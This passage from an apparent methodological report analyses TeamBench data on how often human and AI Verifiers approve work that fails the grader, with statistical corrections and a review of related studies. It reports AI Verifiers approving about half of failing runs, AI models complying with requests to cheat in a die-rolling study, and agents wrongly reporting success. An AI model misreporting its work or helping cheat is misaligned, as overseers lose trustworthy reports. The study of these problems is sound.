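| About half of the change removed | 42.4% | 47.0% |
| Code from before the change | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Code from an unrelated task | 51.4% | 1.4% |

The original changes score 100% because Paltenghi and Chandra kept only those that passed. Passing the test commands was poor evidence that anyone had done the task, since more than half of the commands also passed on code from before the change. Many tested only something general, such as whether the program would build. SWE-bench guards against this by requiring some of its tests to fail before the repair and pass afterwards.

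The half-removed changes may be the most relevant comparison for studies of people, because participants are more likely to submit incomplete work than unrelated work. Both graders passed more than 40% of these changes. Some of the removed code may not have mattered much, but the result suggests that a grader that is good at detecting missing work can still pass a lot of unfinished work.

Running the grader on the untouched starting files also gives a baseline for partial scores. Some checks only confirm that the participant hasn't broken anything, so they pass before the session begins. If six of ten checks pass on the starting files, a partial score of 0.6 can mean that the participant achieved nothing.

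Of TeamBench's 90 leaderboard tasks, 57 cleared the audit. A task had to pass the check against a known solution and, where applicable, mutation testing, and its pass rates had to differ by at least ten percentage points across AI models. The pass-rate condition makes a task useful for comparing models, but it isn't evidence that the grades are correct. The audit also included AI judges' opinions, but these didn't affect which tasks cleared it.

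The 33 tasks that didn't clear the audit include 11 on which the best AI run scored at least 0.9 but no run passed. These tasks may simply be hard, but a single check that is impossible to satisfy would produce the same pattern, as well as near misses like those in the human pilot.

### When the participant may be right

A participant who reports a pass is most likely to be right when the work fails only one check and that check is unstable, depends on the environment or requires something the instructions don't mention. The participant is much less likely to be right when several unrelated checks fail for reasons a reviewer can trace to written requirements. The partial score doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to look at which checks failed.

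In TeamBench's pilot, the verdict and the grade disagreed in 23 or 25 of the 28 sessions, depending on whether the one rejected session passed the grader. That is few enough for experts to examine every disagreement. Researchers could first rerun the failed checks in the original containers, which would settle many questions about the replay without expert judgement.

For the remaining disagreements, two experts could independently read the full requirements, the saved work and the failed check, without knowing what the participant had decided. They could ask, as Aggarwal and Hu asked their AI judges, whether every competent person who followed the written instructions would pass the check. If not, the check is too strict, though the work may still be wrong for another reason. To confirm a failure, the experts should cite a written requirement and, where possible, give an input on which the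 work breaks it.

The grader should judge each session against the instructions the Verifier saw. If those instructions forbid discarding garbled orders and a Team's pipeline discards them, the grader is right to fail the session, even if the plan left out that rule and the Executor followed the plan completely.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a larger review, in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours examining possible faults in the benchmark's tasks and had to cite the exact line that supported each decision. They set aside 73 tasks, 32 of them because the tests were insufficient and 19 because of defects in the grading software or its environment. When they corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a new solution from the corrected instructions. They accepted the correction only if that solution passed the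 hidden tests.

The PatchDiff results suggest that experts will leave some cases undecided. Researchers can report the gap twice, counting the undecided sessions first as passes and then as failures, to show how much it depends on them. TeamBench plans a set of expert-adjudicated tasks. This would make the grades more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show which of the pilot's participants were right unless experts also reviewed their saved work.

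The experts should also review sessions that both the participant and the grader marked as a pass. Reviewing only the disagreements can reveal checks that are too strict, but it would miss faulty work that the participant marked as a pass and a too-lenient check let through.

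## How to calculate the gap and its effect on a study

Once researchers have checked their grader and trust its results, they can use each session's verdict and grade to place it in one of four groups. They can then calculate the attestation gap from the sizes of those groups, along with better measures of how well the reviewers judged.

The pilot with people is too small to illustrate this well, but TeamBench also has a much larger set of verdicts from AI agents. Three small AI models filled the Planner, Executor and Verifier roles in every combination, and 1,083 of the runs have both a verdict and a grade.

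| | Passes the grader | Fails the grader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "pass" | 285 | 384 | 669 |
| Verdict "fail" | 20 | 394 | 414 |
| Total | 305 | 778 | 1,083 |

Let *p* be the true pass rate, here the share of runs that pass the grader (305/1,083, or 28.2%). The *false-accept rate*, *a*, is the share of failing work that received a pass verdict (384/778, or 49.4%). The *false-reject rate*, *r*, is the share of passing work that received a fail verdict (20/305, or 6.6%).

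Some pass verdicts go to passing work and others to failing work. Passing work makes up a share *p* of the runs, and a share 1 − *r* of it gets a pass verdict. Failing work makes up the other 1 − *p*, and a share *a* of it gets one. Adding the two gives

attested rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Subtracting *p* gives the attestation gap:

gap = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pr*.

For the AI Verifiers, the attested rate is 61.8% and the gap is 33.6 percentage points. Subtracting false rejects from false accepts and dividing by the number of runs gives the same gap: (384 − 20)/1,083.

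Only 285 of the 669 pass verdicts (42.6%) were correct. Overall, 62.7% of the verdicts matched the grade, which is worse than the 71.8% that a Verifier would have achieved by rejecting every run. The verdicts were still informative, since only 5% of the rejected runs passed the grader.

### Why the gap is a poor measure of reviewers

False accepts and false rejects cancel out in the gap. If half the work passes and both error rates are 30%, the gap is zero even though three verdicts in ten are wrong.

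The gap also depends on how hard the tasks are. With the AI Verifiers' error rates, it would be 44 points if 10% of the work passed and 5 points if 80% did. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the pass rate at which the bias changes direction, which is *a*/(*a* + *r*) in this notation. For these Verifiers it is 88%, and above that their verdicts would understate completion.

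The results for the three Verifier models show how misleading a comparison of gaps can be:

| Verifier | Runs with a verdict | Pass the grader | Attested as passing | Gap (points) | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Pass verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 30% | 72% | 42 | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 | 43% | 79% | 36 | 77% | 19% | 45% |
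| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 22% | 50% | 28 | 36% | 3% | 43% |

Gemini 3 Flash was more likely than Claude Haiku 4.5 to approve failing work, but its gap is smaller because more of the work it reviewed was good and it wrongly rejected some of that work. The last column is no better for ranking the models. GPT-5.4 Mini was the least likely of the three to approve failing work, but it also reviewed the most failing work, so its pass verdicts were no more reliable than the others'. A study that publishes all four counts lets readers separate these effects.

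### Verdicts that were never written

The experiment had 2,025 runs, and 942 of them ended without a valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or a Verifier that never finished its turn. The 49.4% false-accept rate leaves these runs out. TeamBench also reports the rate with every missing verdict counted as a fail, which makes the 384 false accepts a share of 778 + 942 = 1,720 failing runs, or 22.3%. This change in counting also reduces the gap from 33.6 points to 18.0, although the Verifiers' judgments are the same.

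Someone deciding whether to trust an AI Verifier's verdict needs the 49.4% rate. The 22.3% rate is relevant to a company that releases work only after a pass verdict, because a missing verdict would then hold the work back. Neither figure shows how the Verifiers would have judged the 942 runs without a verdict. If they had approved all of them, the false-accept rate would have been 77%.

The lower figure also assumes that all 942 runs contained failing work. Some may have contained correct work, because the grader fails any run without a valid verdict. If these runs had passed at the same 28.2% rate as the others, the false-accept rate would be 26.4%.

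The missing verdicts were spread unevenly across the three models. Each model served as Verifier in 675 runs. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a valid verdict in 82% of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 49% and Gemini 3 Flash in 29%. The combined false-accept rate therefore gives the most weight to GPT-5.4 Mini, the most careful model. The simple average of the three models' false-accept rates is 58%.

Missing verdicts can also distort comparisons between settings. Heng reanalysed TeamBench runs by six AI models and found that teams passed 35.4% of the time, against 15.9% for a single agent with the same information. Most of that difference came from missing sign-off files. When Heng passed runs that had failed only because the file was missing, as TeamBench's leaderboard does, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

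### What totals alone can show

Some studies report how many sessions participants attested as passing and how many passed the grader, but not how many did both. The gap can still be calculated exactly because it needs only these totals. The number of false accepts is at least the number of sessions attested as passing minus the number that passed the grader. It is at most the number attested as passing or the number that failed the grader, whichever is smaller.

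In TeamBench's Hybrid setting, where one person reviewed the work of two AI agents, participants attested 16 of 17 sessions as passing and the grader passed four. There were thus 13 failing sessions and only one fail verdict, so people approved at least 12 of the 13. The single rejection leaves two possibilities:

| | If the rejected session failed the grader | If the rejected session passed the grader |
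|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 12 of 13 (92%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| False-reject rate | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Pass verdicts that were correct | 4 of 16 (25%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |

At least 12 of the 17 sessions ended in a false accept. Ten people took part, and at most five of them had a session that ended differently, so at least five approved failing work in every session they did. One or two careless participants therefore can't explain the high rate.

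The false-accept rate is also less sensitive than the gap to possible errors in the replay. Suppose the replay wrongly failed some near misses and nine Hybrid sessions really passed. The gap would drop from 71 points to 41, but people would still have approved at least seven of the eight remaining failures. Eight sessions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

These limits are narrow only because nearly everyone clicked "pass". For the AI Verifiers, the false-accept rate could be anywhere from 47% to 86% based on the totals alone.

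### Testing whether the gap could be chance

Verdicts and grades come from the same sessions, so comparing them requires a test for paired data, such as McNemar's test. It sets aside the sessions where verdict and grade agree, and counts the false accepts, *b*, and the false rejects, *c*. If participants' verdicts gave the right pass rate on average, each disagreement would be equally likely to be of either kind. The test calculates the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

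All 11 of TeamBench's human Team sessions were false accepts. Eleven fair coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001. For Hybrid, the split is either 12 to 0 or 13 to 1, and the probability is 0.002 or less either way. With larger samples, researchers can use the approximation (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. The AI Verifiers' 384 false accepts and 20 false rejects give 328.

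The exact coin-toss version raises fewer false alarms than intended in small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that its false alarm rate was barely more than 3%, even with 100 pairs, when the intended rate was 5%. The mid-*p* variant came closer to 5% by counting only half the probability of the observed result. Five disagreements in the same direction give a p-value of 0.063 on the exact test and 0.031 on the mid-*p* test. Because the choice of version can decide whether a small pilot reports a significant gap, researchers should make it before they see the data.

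Both versions assume that the sessions are independent, so repeat participants make the result look too certain, just as they make the confidence intervals too narrow. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* faced the same problem when it compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers. It used a version of the test by Durkalski and colleagues that first calculates one score per pair of respondents. Applied to sessions, person *k*'s score is

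*d*ₖ = (false accepts − false rejects) / number of sessions,

and the test statistic is (Σ*d*ₖ)²/Σ*d*ₖ². If three people had shared the Verifier role across all 11 Team sessions, each would score 1 and the statistic would be 9/3 = 3, which isn't significant. The ordinary formula gives 11. The approximation is rough with so few people, but the example shows how much of the apparent certainty could come from repetition.

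### How verdicts distort an uplift estimate

In an uplift study, what matters is how verdict errors affect the difference between the group with AI access and the group without it. The formula for the attested rate can also be written as

attested rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*.

If *a* and *r* are the same in both groups, the first term cancels when researchers subtract one group's attested rate from the other's, leaving the true effect multiplied by 1 − *a* − *r*.

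Suppose AI access raises the true pass rate from 30% to 50%. Participants in both groups approve 40% of failing work and reject 5% of passing work, so the attested difference is 0.55 times the true one. The attested pass rates are 56.5% and 67.5%, a difference of 11 points instead of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need about 90 people per group if it used independent grades, but about 300 if it used participants' verdicts.

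Medical researchers have studied the same problem. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considered a trial of 2,512 patients that could detect a difference of 5.4 points with perfect measurement. If the measure correctly classified only 80% of patients with the outcome and 80% of those without it, the smallest detectable difference would be larger but still below 10 points. A large trial can tolerate errors of that size, but the Hybrid participants' errors were far worse. If their one rejection was correct, the factor is 1 − 12/13, or 0.08, and a true improvement of 20 points would appear as 1.5.

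Unequal error rates are a more serious problem because they can create an effect where none exists. Suppose the true pass rate is 30% in both groups and nobody rejects passing work. Suppose also that people without AI approve 40% of their failing work and people with AI approve 70%, perhaps because AI-written code looks more finished.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
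| False-accept rate | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Attested rate | 58% | 79% | 21 points |

A larger sample would only make researchers more confident in the false result. With 200 people per group, the 21-point difference would be more than four times its standard error.

The error can also hide a benefit. If AI access raised the true pass rate from 30% to 45% but made people more suspicious, so that false accepts fell from 70% to 40%, the attested rate would drop from 79% to 67%. In general, the attested effect equals the true effect plus the difference between the two groups' gaps. Even a large gap would not bias the estimate if it were equal in both groups, but equal error rates don't produce equal gaps unless the pass rates are also equal.

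*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reaches the same conclusions about drug trials that rely on patients' reports. Errors on a yes-or-no outcome generally make a treatment look less effective than it is if they are equally common in both groups, while unequal errors can bias the estimate in either direction. TeamBench's pilot can't show which case applies to AI-assisted work, because it has no verdicts from people working alone.

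### Correcting the attested rate

If researchers know *a* and *r*, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true pass rate:

*p* = (attested rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If Verifiers in a new study have the AI models' combined error rates and attest 70% of the work as passing, the corrected pass rate is (0.70 − 0.494)/0.440, or 47%.

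The method works well with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to classify pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On a test set, the model recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the others, so 1 − *a* − *r* was 0.84. The researchers then corrected the model's results on a much larger set. To calculate the uncertainty, they resampled whole papers rather than single pairs, since pairs from the same paper are related. In a study with repeat participants, researchers could resample people in the same way.

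The correction becomes unreliable when nearly everyone reports a pass. Suppose people approve 95% of failing work and 98% of passing work, so that 1 − *a* − *r* is 0.03. If 96 of 100 sessions end in a pass verdict, the corrected pass rate is 33%. One more pass verdict makes it 67%, and one fewer makes it zero. If people approve everything, their verdicts don't depend on the quality of the work, so the formula divides zero by zero.

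The corrected result can be impossible. In one of their examples, Cappelleri and Chambers corrected the responses of 112 patients who took sildenafil and got an estimate of −4.5 patients who had not improved. They had to change one of the assumed error rates to get a usable answer.

Using error rates from one group to correct another can also make a false effect larger. In the invented study with no true effect, researchers might measure the 40% false-accept rate in the group without AI and apply it to both groups. The corrected result would be right for that group, at 30%, but would be (0.79 − 0.40)/0.60 = 65% for the group with AI. The correction would enlarge the false effect from 21 points to 35.

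Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two AI judges marked two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but made the uncertainty ranges too wide to be useful.

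### Grading a random sample

Researchers can instead collect verdicts for every session, grade a random sample of the sessions, and use those grades to adjust the full set of verdicts. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. According to *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a study of errors in US farm counts, Tenenbein proposed it in the early 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed a similar idea for machine-learning predictions. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the gap measured in the graded sessions from the attested rate among the ungraded ones.

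Suppose a study has 500 sessions and researchers replay 100 of them at random. Participants attested that 84 of those 100 passed, but only 40 did, so the measured gap is 44 percentage points. If the attested rate in the other 400 sessions is 85%, their estimated pass rate is 85 − 44 = 41%.

Using the 400 extra self-reported verdicts can make the estimate less precise. If the 100 graded sessions include 45 false accepts and one false reject, the standard error of the adjusted estimate is 5.5 points. The 40% pass rate of the graded sample alone has a standard error of 4.9 points.

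*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness with a weight, λ:

estimate = graded pass rate + λ × (attested rate in ungraded sessions − attested rate in graded sessions).

A weight of 1 gives the simple adjustment, and a weight of 0 ignores the ungraded sessions. The best weight depends on how closely verdicts track grades. In this example it is about 0.3, and the 400 extra verdicts lower the standard error to 4.7 points, about as much as eight more replays would. Even this small gain is uncertain, because researchers must estimate the weight from the same data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that the method beats the graded sample alone only if the correlation between verdicts and grades is high enough for the sample size.

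Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, even the simple adjustment is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. This holds when the graded sessions are a random sample from the same study. If they come from elsewhere, such as an earlier study with easier tasks, the pass rates will differ and the adjustment will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen is still valid then, as long as the error rates stay the same. That is a strong assumption about people, who may find mistakes harder to spot on harder tasks. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful for old studies that kept verdicts but no snapshots, and researchers who use it should report results for a range of plausible error rates.

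The Rogan–Gladen correction is seldom worth using when a random sample of sessions has been graded. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the pass rate of the graded sessions alone. Their formula implies that, even with unlimited verdicts and equal error rates, the correction can be more precise only if both error rates are below about 15%. With the error rates and pass rate of TeamBench's AI Verifiers, the corrected estimate's variance would be five times that of the estimate from the graded sample alone.

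These corrections are unnecessary in most studies with a grading script. Once researchers have written the script and saved the snapshots, replaying another session takes little more than computer time, so they can grade every session instead of estimating error rates.

Sampling makes more sense when each grade needs expert time or scarce equipment. It can also correct for the script's errors. Suppose a script passes 30% of 600 sessions, and experts review a random 100. The script passes 30 of those 100 and the experts pass 36, because the script wrongly fails eight sessions and wrongly passes two. If the script's pass rate in the other 500 is also 30%, the simple adjustment gives 36%, with a standard error of 3.7 points instead of the 4.8 from the expert reviews alone. Matching that precision with experts alone would take about 165 reviews. The script's grades improve precision far more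 than participants' verdicts did in the earlier example, because they agree with the experts in 90 of the 100 sessions.

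## Why people report success on unfinished work

TeamBench's pilot shows that people approved work that failed the grader, but it doesn't show why. To isolate a cause, researchers would have to give people the same failing work under two conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether they can run the tests, and compare how often they approve it. Neither the pilot nor any of the experiments discussed below did this. Those experiments dealt with other kinds of self-report: how much time people thought AI had saved them, how many questions they thought they had answered correctly, and what numbers they said they had rolled on a die.

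Someone who approves failing work may mistakenly believe that it passes, or may dishonestly approve it knowing that it fails. A hurried participant may also click "pass" without forming any belief about the work. The stored verdict is the same in each case, but the pilot's activity logs and surveys give some evidence of which occurred.

### What the Verifiers could check

TeamBench's AI Verifiers can't run the program. In a worked example on the project site, they can only open files and search for text. The human Verifiers probably had the same restriction, because Kim and colleagues say the participants' workspace mirrored the agents', with identical file access, grading and sign-off.

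This makes faults easier to miss, but reading alone can evidently catch many of them. In the benchmark's larger experiment, AI Verifiers with the same restriction rejected about half of the failing runs and seldom rejected good ones. The human Verifiers rejected at most one of 24 failing sessions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed and a language model can read a whole project in seconds.

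Some participants may have clicked "pass" even though they had seen failed checks, in which case they didn't lack information. Kim and colleagues asked Hybrid participants how often they had overridden the grader, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average answer was 2.41, and the answer was 3 or more in nine of the 17 sessions. The question makes most sense if participants could see some of the grader's results before giving their verdict. However, the platform description doesn't make clear what a Verifier saw, and a participant who saw no results might have taken the question to be about overruling the AI agents.

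Even if participants saw failed checks, overriding them can't explain every false accept. The 17 Hybrid sessions had at least 12 false accepts, and at least three of these must have come from the eight sessions in which participants answered 1 or 2. The average answer of 2.41 also means that at most three answers were "always".

### Haste

The activity logs differ sharply between the three settings:

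| | Solo | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a session | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Median length | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |

Two actions are barely enough to open something and approve it, though the logs may not count reading or scrolling. Three minutes is also very little time to compare a list of requirements with a program somebody else wrote, and some of it may have been spent waiting for the agents. One Hybrid session lasted less than a minute.

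Haste is the best-supported explanation for the Hybrid verdicts, but it can't explain all of them. Eight Hybrid sessions lasted three minutes or longer, and by the same arithmetic at least three of them were false accepts. A short session may also be a symptom of already trusting the agents or not caring about the verdict.

Team sessions lasted almost nine times as long, and the Verifiers approved all of them. The Verifiers may still have been hasty, because the session times are for the whole team and the published medians don't separate reviewing from waiting. A Verifier could have waited 24 minutes for the others and then reviewed their work in two. Verifiers may also have done the least, since they sent a median of five chat messages, compared with eight for Planners and ten for Executors.

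After each session, team members could choose up to three factors that had most affected the outcome. They chose time pressure in 17 of the 32 surveys, more than any other factor, and missing information across roles in 14. Both are good explanations for unfinished work, but they don't explain why a Verifier called it finished. The Verifier had the full requirements and could have reported that the team ran out of time.

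When asked what would have helped, Solo participants rated more time alone at 2.17 out of 5, lower than more expertise or any kind of teammate. Yet only one of their 12 sessions passed the grader. They may have been stuck, so that more time would not have helped, or many of them may have thought they had finished. The platform stored no Solo verdicts, so this rating is the pilot's closest record of what people thought of work they had done alone.

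Participants reported missed verification in only four of the 32 Team surveys. It is misleading to contrast this with the AI Verifiers' high false-accept rate, as Kim and colleagues do, because the survey recorded what participants thought had gone wrong, while the AI rate comes from comparing verdicts with grades. By the grader's count, the human Verifier missed something in all 11 Team sessions.

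The four surveys came from at most four sessions, so in at least seven sessions nobody blamed the verification in a survey, even though it had let failing work through. People who sincerely believed the work had passed would respond this way, because they couldn't report a fault they hadn't noticed. This is only weak evidence that they were mistaken rather than dishonest, since someone who had knowingly approved bad work might not admit it in a survey either.

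### Trust in teammates

Hybrid participants rated their trust in both the AI Executor and the AI Planner at 3.71 out of 5 on average, and the quality of the Executor's work at 3.59. People with a fairly good opinion of the agents have some reason to check their work less.

The ratings can't show that trust led to the approvals. Participants gave them after the session, so approving the work may have made them more inclined to say they trusted its source. Participants also approved the work in 16 of the 17 sessions, which leaves too few rejections for a comparison. A useful comparison would need enough sceptical participants to show whether they rejected failing work more often than trusting participants did.

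Trust in AI also can't explain the Team verdicts, because the teammates were people. Participants may trust any teammate who says the work is done. Rejecting the work of two people who have just spent 26 minutes on it may also be more awkward than rejecting a program's work. The pilot had no data that could test either idea.

Participants seemed to see some value in checking. Team members rated the Verifier's value at 3.75, and Hybrid participants rated it at 3.29. Team members also leaned towards agreeing that a stronger Verifier would have changed the outcome (3.53), though a little less than for a stronger Executor (3.72). These averages combine answers from all three roles, so they don't show what the Verifiers thought of their own reviews.

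People may also trust AI work because it looks finished. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI breaks the usual link between how good work looks and how competent its author is. With AI help, a novice's essay can read like an expert's. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who treats messy code as a warning sign would get no warning when an agent writes tidy code that contains a wrong rule. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement. In the pilot, the Verifiers approved Team work as readily as Hybrid work, even though Team work was made without AI and scored lower on average.

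### When "pass" means nearly finished

Some Verifiers may have noticed a fault but thought the work was good enough. They could only choose "pass" or "fail", so they could not approve everything except the handling of garbled orders. This could explain the near misses in Hybrid, but is unlikely to explain the five lowest-scoring Team sessions.

Professional programmers also stop work before it is completely finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well. The researchers chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. Developers submitted their work when they were satisfied with it, and another developer usually reviewed it and could ask for changes.

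All the developers said they submitted only high-quality work, but after review they spent another 9 minutes per task on average without AI and 15 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This is the closest the trial comes to testing claims of completion, and it suggests that "finished" often means "ready for someone else to check". That is reasonable when a reviewer comes next, but in the pilot the Verifier was the reviewer.

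### Judging one's own work with AI

The same trial is better known for finding that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers also self-reported how long they spent on each task, and Becker and colleagues checked these times against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the developers' own times and 25% according to the recordings. The developers therefore reported their working time fairly accurately but misjudged how AI had affected it.

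A developer can time a task done with AI but can't observe how long the same task would have taken without it. The developer has to estimate that, and optimism about AI can skew the estimate. Experts in economics and machine learning who had only read about the study predicted even larger time savings than the developers did, at 39% and 38% respectively. They weren't judging their own work, so a general belief in AI's usefulness was enough to produce the error.

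People can check whether work is complete by inspecting the files, rather than having to estimate, so the trial's result is only weak evidence about why they approve failing work. Most relevantly, it suggests that experience may not correct an expectation. After many hours of work with AI, the developers' average estimate of the time AI saved had moved only from 24% to 20%.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

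METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. In surveys, 30 to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

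Even the time records, which had been accurate in the first trial, became harder to trust because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some struggled to say how long each task had taken. A developer who says today that AI saves 20% of their time could well be right. The first trial shows that such beliefs can be badly wrong, but it doesn't measure how accurate they are now.

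Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied a judgement closer to deciding whether a task is complete. They gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, each shown beside a ChatGPT window, and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. After the last problem, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four.

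Without AI, people who do badly on such tests tend to overestimate themselves the most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). This effect disappeared among these participants, so overestimation wasn't concentrated among weak performers. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, so recruiting participants who know AI well may not make self-reports more accurate.

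The participants may also have used the tool too little. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. A Hybrid participant who approved an agent's work after two actions may have made a similar mistake.

A second study by Fernandes and colleagues, with 452 participants, included a group without AI and paid people for accurate self-assessment. It found the same pattern. But people often overestimate themselves without AI too, so AI may not be responsible for the full four points.

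An overestimate of four questions out of 20 is 20% of the test. If Verifiers overrated work by the same margin, work that met 80% of the requirements would look complete, and work that met 30% would look half finished. The average Hybrid session scored 0.79, so an error of this size could explain many of the Hybrid approvals, but not those of the worst Team sessions. This calculation is only an illustration, because the test-takers estimated their own total scores, while the Verifiers made one decision about work by others.

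People who use AI sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and in all five conditions they did better than they had predicted. People with no AI access underestimated their scores by 0.93 points on average, and people with ordinary AI access by 0.53. The differences between the conditions could be due to chance. The errors may have gone in the opposite direction from those in the law-school experiment partly because these participants were predicting a result, while participants in the law-school experiment were judging answers they had already given.

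Participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* could also tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent. On average, a person's confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 75% of the time without AI and 70% of the time with ordinary AI access. Guessing would score 50%. The conditions did not differ significantly.

Becker and colleagues similarly found that developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but that AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. In both experiments, people were better at ranking than at judging the overall level. A pass or fail verdict can hide this ability, because a Verifier might be less sure about one piece of work than another and still approve both.

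### Dishonesty and the cost of a wrong verdict

Kim and colleagues mention no reward for a correct verdict or penalty for a wrong one in their account of the pilot. They also describe the task procedure as single-pass, so a "fail" may have ended the session with no chance to repair the work. If so, participants had little to gain from a careful review. This fits the three-minute Hybrid sessions well, but the pilot had no comparison group with something at stake.

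The participants whom Fernandes and colleagues paid for accurate self-assessment still overestimated their scores, which suggests that money doesn't easily correct a sincere misjudgement. Payment might help more when people haven't looked at the work at all, since they could judge it more accurately by spending time reviewing it.

Rewarding completed tasks creates a different problem, because participants can then profit from falsely reporting success. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this kind of temptation with a die. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes would earn 60. Since participants knew what they had rolled, a pattern of inflated reports couldn't be an honest mistake.

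About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

| How participants instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

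The 15% figure is a little harsh, because Köbis and colleagues counted every dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Their main findings held when they used the reported numbers instead. They had expected more cheating with example data and the dial, because these methods let people benefit from a lie without stating it explicitly.

In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked AI agents to cheat more often than human agents. The 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both, and classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating.

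The experiment's participants reported a payoff and could easily see whether their report was true. The pilot's Verifiers had to work out whether a program met its requirements, and they had no known financial reason to lie. Hybrid participants delegated the work to AI but gave the verdict themselves, which most resembles the condition in which 95% of the experiment's participants were honest. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that most of the Hybrid participants' false passes were lies.

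People don't always report their own results honestly. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), another die-rolling experiment, participants who received no advice reported an average of 4.22, although honest reports would average 3.5. AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty raised the average to 4.99, roughly doubling the inflation. Advice that encouraged honesty made no difference. In a study that pays for each completed task, some people may therefore report false passes with or without AI, and a reminder to be honest may not stop them.

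If Hybrid participants saw failed checks before clicking "pass", they knew that their verdict disagreed with the grader's. They could still have been honest, because they might have thought the check was wrong or the fault too small to matter. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what was on the screen and why the participant disagreed.

Dishonesty would be a greater concern if participants could have an AI agent write the completion report. Köbis and colleagues also recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to follow instructions. About half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused, whereas the AI models overwhelmingly complied. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A participant who told such an AI agent to get the task marked as complete, whatever its condition, could get a false pass without clicking the button.

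## Why AI agents report success on unfinished work

Hybrid sessions in TeamBench's pilot were usually too short for participants to check the files carefully, and the quickest thing to read is the agent's closing report. Someone who relies on that report will approve failing work whenever the agent wrongly reports success. The pilot doesn't show how much participants relied on these reports. Much larger experiments on agents alone show how often the reports are wrong, and therefore what participants are likely to read, but not how people respond to them.

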